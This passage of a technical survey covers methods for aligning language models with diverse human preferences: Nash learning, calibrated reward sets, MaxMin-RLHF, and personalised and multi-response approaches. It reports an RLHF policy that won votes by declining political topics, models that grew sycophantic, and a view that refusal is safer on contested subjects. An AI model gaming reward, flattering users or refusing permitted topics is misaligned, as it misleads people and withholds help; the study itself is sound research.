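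The Follower is useful when someone rejects the first answer and asks for another. It replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A, so three answers cover the whole cycle. In the equal cycle, a user has a 67% chance of seeing their favourite within two answers and a 100% chance within three, compared with 56% and 70% for independent draws from the Nash mixture. A chatbot that avoided repeating itself would do as well as the Follower in this example. If one response beats all the others, the Follower can't improve on it, so without a KL limit a low-income student who asked again about college would get the same answer.

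The researchers trained a single small language model to play both roles, using the five HelpSteer2 voters as the preference model. The Leader's answers did about as well as a Nash-MD policy's, winning 50.3% of the time. The Follower's answers beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time and the Nash-MD policy's 59.4%. The Follower had the advantage of a first draft to improve, but the training also made a difference, because when the Nash-MD policy was given the same instruction to improve its own drafts, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time.

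The same five voters served in both training and evaluation, and a policy could win their votes without giving useful replies. The RLHF policy had collapsed into a stock reply that declined to discuss political topics, but it still beat the original model in 59% of comparisons because two of the voters rewarded short and simple text.

In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, an AI judge compared answers with those of a reference model. The length-corrected win rate rose from 9% before training to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. On a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, the Leader improved from 67% to 72%, but the Follower fell to 62%.

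## Pairwise calibration and the use of many reward models

In the student-aid example, Nash learning and RLHF with a weak KL limit each train a single policy that hardly ever mentions the grants. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward functions, so that the share of functions preferring a response matches the share of raters who voted for it, and then training a separate policy for each function.

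### Ten functions and a 70–30 split

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. Ten equally weighted reward functions match this split if seven score A higher and three score B higher. The same ten functions must also match the raters' split on every other pair. If raters split evenly between C and D, five functions must score C higher and five must score D higher, and if all raters prefer E to F, all ten must score E higher.

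In general, each function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The set's prediction is the total weight of the functions that favour A:

$$\hat{p}(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\{r_j(A) > r_j(B)\}$$

Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated when, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that favour one response matches the share of raters who do. They measure the error as the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs of responses from the starting model. If 70% of raters favoured response A but only six of the ten functions did, the error on that pair would be 0.1², or 0.01.

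A single Bradley–Terry model can also match a 70–30 split, with a score gap of 0.85. But it can't match all three win rates in the earlier example with five raters. Two functions can match them together if one ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

With a weak KL limit, a policy trained on the single score hardly ever gives B, while a system that picks one of the ten policies at random for each request gives B about three times in ten. Calibrated functions produce this result only if the KL limit is weak enough that each policy nearly always gives the response its own function scores higher. With gaps of 1, the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, each policy does so 73% of the time, and the mixture gives A only 59% of the time.

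### Training each function on the remaining error

The first reward model learns to predict the share of raters who chose each response, so a 70–30 vote enters training as 0.7 and not as a win for A. Suppose it ends up scoring A higher. On its own, it then predicts that everyone prefers A, which leaves an error $e$ of 0.7 − 1, or −0.3. The next function trains on these leftover errors by minimising

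$$\left(e - \sigma(r_j(A) - r_j(B))\right)^2$$

and the negative error pushes it towards B. The software then recalculates the weights of all the functions so far. On this pair, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 remove the error completely. The procedure continues with whatever error remains across the dataset, and every additional function costs another training run.

The method needs the raters' vote shares on each pair but not their identities. In theory, one label per pair would be enough, because the randomness of drawing $n$ raters adds the same amount to the expected error of every candidate set of reward models. For a pair with a true share of $p$, that amount is $p(1-p)/n$. Halpern and colleagues' experiments used only datasets with several judgments per pair.

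### How many functions are enough

For one prompt with $m$ responses, some set of $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ reward functions (46 for ten responses) matches every pairwise vote share exactly. But finding such a set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

An approximate match needs fewer functions. If we draw $k$ raters at random and have each function reproduce one rater's preferences, the expected squared error on a pair with a true share of $p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The same bound holds for the expected error averaged across all pairs, so at least one draw must have an average squared error of at most $1/(4k)$.

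| Functions | Squared error at most | Equivalent miss in the predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.025 | 16 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

The bound doesn't depend on the number of raters or prompts, but the theorem only proves that a good set exists. Developers never see a rater's complete preferences, so they can't build the set this way, and the theorem doesn't show that training on leftover errors will produce one. Squared error also gives little weight to small minorities. Leaving out a group of 5% of raters adds at most 0.05², or 0.0025, to the error on any pair, so a set could meet the bound in the last row without representing that group at all.

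Halpern and colleagues also prove a theorem about removing extreme functions from a set without losing much calibration. A function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best possible function does. In the MultiPref dataset, the majority side of a pair has 63% of the votes on average. The best possible function therefore disagrees with 37% of choices and the worst with 63%, less than twice as many, so no function counts as extreme. The theorem matters only for data in which raters agree much more.

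### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained eight functions per dataset, starting from the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average share of the majority side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM (judgments from AI models) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

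The baseline for each set was an ideal single function that always sides with the majority. On a pair that splits people 70–30, that function predicts 100% and has an error of 0.3², or 0.09. On new prompts, sets of two to four trained functions had a lower error than this baseline in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six functions.

The comparison is fair for a single reward model used with a policy that always gives the top-scoring response. It is less fair as a test of the reward model itself, because a Bradley–Terry model predicts a probability and could in principle have no error on a pair that splits votes 70–30. Beating the ideal single function therefore doesn't prove that several functions predict votes better than an ordinary reward model.

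The researchers checked that the functions differed by having them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The Kendall correlations between functions ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 for the Reddit summaries. The functions clearly rank responses differently, but their rankings may not match the preferences of any real group of people, because functions trained on leftover errors could also differ by fitting noise.

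### What anonymous votes leave open

Suppose raters split evenly over whether a reply to a grieving person should mention faith, and over whether an answer to a tax question should be short or long. At least three different populations of raters could have produced these votes.

| Preferred replies | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faith, short | 50% | 0% | 25% |
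| Faith, long | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Secular, short | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Secular, long | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Two reward functions, one favouring religious replies and short answers, the other secular replies and long answers, are perfectly calibrated for all three populations, even though nobody in population 2 holds either combination of preferences. This mismatch does no harm if the system draws a new policy for every request. But a person in population 2 who chooses the first policy for its reply about grief will get tax answers of the wrong length every time. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim to find any set of functions that matches the votes, rather than to identify the real groups.

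The same problem arises with three responses to one prompt. Every pair splits evenly if half the raters rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, but also if all six possible rankings are equally common. B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of raters in the second. Only richer answers, such as full rankings or a choice of the best of several responses, can distinguish the two cases.

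An even split may also come from people who had no preference but had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that anonymous forced choices can't support decisions that depend on the kind of disagreement. It compares them with data that include repeated answers from the same rater or an option to abstain. For the table above, a record of who gave each answer, like the one PRISM provides, would be enough. A developer could then count how many people who want faith also want short answers.

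### Helping the worst-off group

When the data do link each rater's choices, a developer can sort the raters into groups and decide how to weigh them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train one reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, and then a single policy that makes the lowest group's average score as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x, y)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

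At each step, the software finds the group with the lowest score and improves the policy for that group. With the student values used earlier and no KL limit, the resulting policy mentions the grants 40% of the time and gives both groups an average utility of 0.46. Always mentioning them would raise the overall average to 0.52, but the better-off students would then have the lowest score, 0.40. The sizes of the groups do not affect which policy the software chooses.

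To find the groups, the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains all of that person's choices, refits each model to its raters, and repeats both steps. The developer must choose the number of groups in advance. In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4 and drawn from two groups with different preferences, the method assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds.

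Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward model on the same kind of data, with one group in a growing majority.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a 2-to-1 majority, the pooled model was already no better than guessing for the minority. Policies trained on the 10-to-1 mixture beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, compared with 58% and 60% for MaxMin. But MaxMin learned from equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a pooled model trained on equal groups, which reached 56% and 52%. MaxMin scored 1 to 8 points higher than that model for all six simulated groups in the study. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters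 and judged the results.

Real raters don't divide neatly into two groups, so someone has to decide how to group them. Personal traits explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, so groups based on age or politics would contain a lot of disagreement. Dividing raters into smaller groups leaves less data for each. It also changes the result, because a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten million in determining which group is worst off.

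### What one policy for several types requires

MaxMin compares scores across groups, but each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero. If a developer adds 1 to every score in the low-income students' model, the model still predicts the same choices. Their score is now 1.1 even when the chatbot never mentions grants, while the better-off students' score is at most 0.5. MaxMin then maximizes only the better-off students' score, and the chatbot never mentions grants.

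Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem. In such a sum, adding a constant to one group's scores raises every response's total equally. They choose the plain average over users as the target, which favours the grant information in the student example. This choice assumes that one unit of score means the same for everyone.

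Anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward across raters, so Shirali and colleagues ask how much more a developer needs to know, and find that a little more information helps. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. If every rater is undecided, a randomly chosen rater who is asked twice will pick A both times 25% of the time. If half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, this happens 50% of the time. The excess over 25% measures how much people differ. Instead of repeating questions, the method trains a model on different comparisons by the same person, estimates the variation from that, and uses the estimate to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization.

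Even much more data doesn't fully solve the problem for direct methods, which skip the reward model. If a member of every user type judges every pair, a loss given by Shirali and colleagues leads to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. It works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A over everyone choosing B are the product of the separate odds, so their score gaps add. If two types have score gaps of 2 and −1, the combined gap is 1, twice their average.

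They prove that with more than three types, every direct loss of this general form that finds the right policy must discard the pairs with disagreement. If four types were each undecided about a pair, such a loss would discard seven labels out of eight. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more training and storage. A developer may therefore need many reward models even to train a single policy.

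### A reward model for each user

The smallest possible group is one person, in which case each user gets a reward model fitted to their own choices and a policy that maximises its score. This requires either enough answers from every user or a way to use answers from similar people. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. To avoid needing a complete model for each person, a developer can store a small set of additional weights or a numerical profile for each user, or put the user's past conversations into the prompt.

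Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalised systems on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. The evidence from people judging a chatbot is weaker. In the follow-up to PRISM, personal codes did only slightly better than pooled training.

An accurate personal reward model can also be hard to train a policy on. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, show this with simulated robots and scripted users who wanted, for example, a certain speed. Some users' reward models gave little guidance for improving the starting policy. Kim and Choi's method first trains a policy for a user whose reward is easier to raise, then uses that policy as the starting point for a harder one. With 12 users, average satisfaction on four tasks was between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.18 to 0.34 when each policy was trained separately, and training took 1.1 hours instead of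 2.6. The robots were simple and the scripted users answered without error, but a chatbot could likewise serve someone badly even if its reward model predicted that person's preferences well.

The more serious worry is that personal reward models may encourage flattery. In a pooled dataset, a response that endorses one user's politics wins with that user and loses with someone who holds the opposite view, so the rewards partly cancel. A personal reward model has no opposing users to offset the reward for agreement. But pooling doesn't prevent flattery, since both versions in the PRISM follow-up became more sycophantic.

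Gârbacea concedes that personal models could isolate people among views they already hold, entrench their present values, or manipulate them. The proposed answer is to let models vary only within safety rules that apply to everyone. That works well for tone and length. But if a user wants to hear that a false rumour is true, somebody has to decide whether the rules forbid it, and that decision applies to all users. Halpern and colleagues cite echo chambers as one reason to keep their sets of functions small, but a small set doesn't remove the danger if each user always stays with the same policy.

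### Several responses and a choice

A system can also leave the matter to the user by writing several responses at once. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how well $k$ responses can do if each user picks a favourite. They want the set to contain something the user likes at least as much as any rival's single response, as often as possible. The best general guarantee is

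$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

or 50% with one response, 67% with two and 90% with nine.

The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom writes one response and wins if the user likes it best. If all players use the same policy, each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching policies, so a rival using any policy fails to beat all $k$ of the other responses at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time. Those $k$ responses can be independent draws from one policy, so the developer doesn't have to train a model to write whole sets of responses.

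Nash learning doesn't provide this guarantee. If 51% of users prefer A to B and there is no KL limit, a hundred draws from its policy all produce A. The policy for the larger game has to be more varied, so it does worse when the system shows only one response. A policy built for nine responses guarantees just 10% with a single draw.

The guarantee also protects small groups only when $k$ is large. A response must sometimes appear if it is the favourite of more than $1/(k+1)$ of users. The low-income students are 20% of users, so they need five responses, and even then the grants have to appear in only about one set in six. With nine responses, the grants must appear in at least half the sets, but few people want to read nine answers to a question about college.

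Anonymous pairs are not enough to train such a policy, because the game depends on how often one response beats all the others for the same user. In the earlier example with evenly split pairs, nobody in one population prefers B to both A and C, while a third of people in the other do. Choices of the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment, come closer to providing this information. Cai and Zheng's results are theoretical, and they note that there is not yet a general guarantee that this kind of training reaches an equilibrium when $k$ is more than one.

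Someone also has to choose a response. Users can do this themselves, but they may choose the one that flatters them. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could have a small model choose for users, based on their characteristics and past behaviour. That model would in effect be a personal reward model and raise the same worries about flattery and isolation.

Halpern and colleagues face the same question with their set of policies. The system could show a response from every policy, merge the responses into one answer, use the policy that fits the user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a collection of policies that covers many ways of weighing people's interests, including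 helping whoever is worst off. Human decision-makers choose from the collection and can compare the policies before committing to a rule, but users have no say unless the decision-makers consult them.
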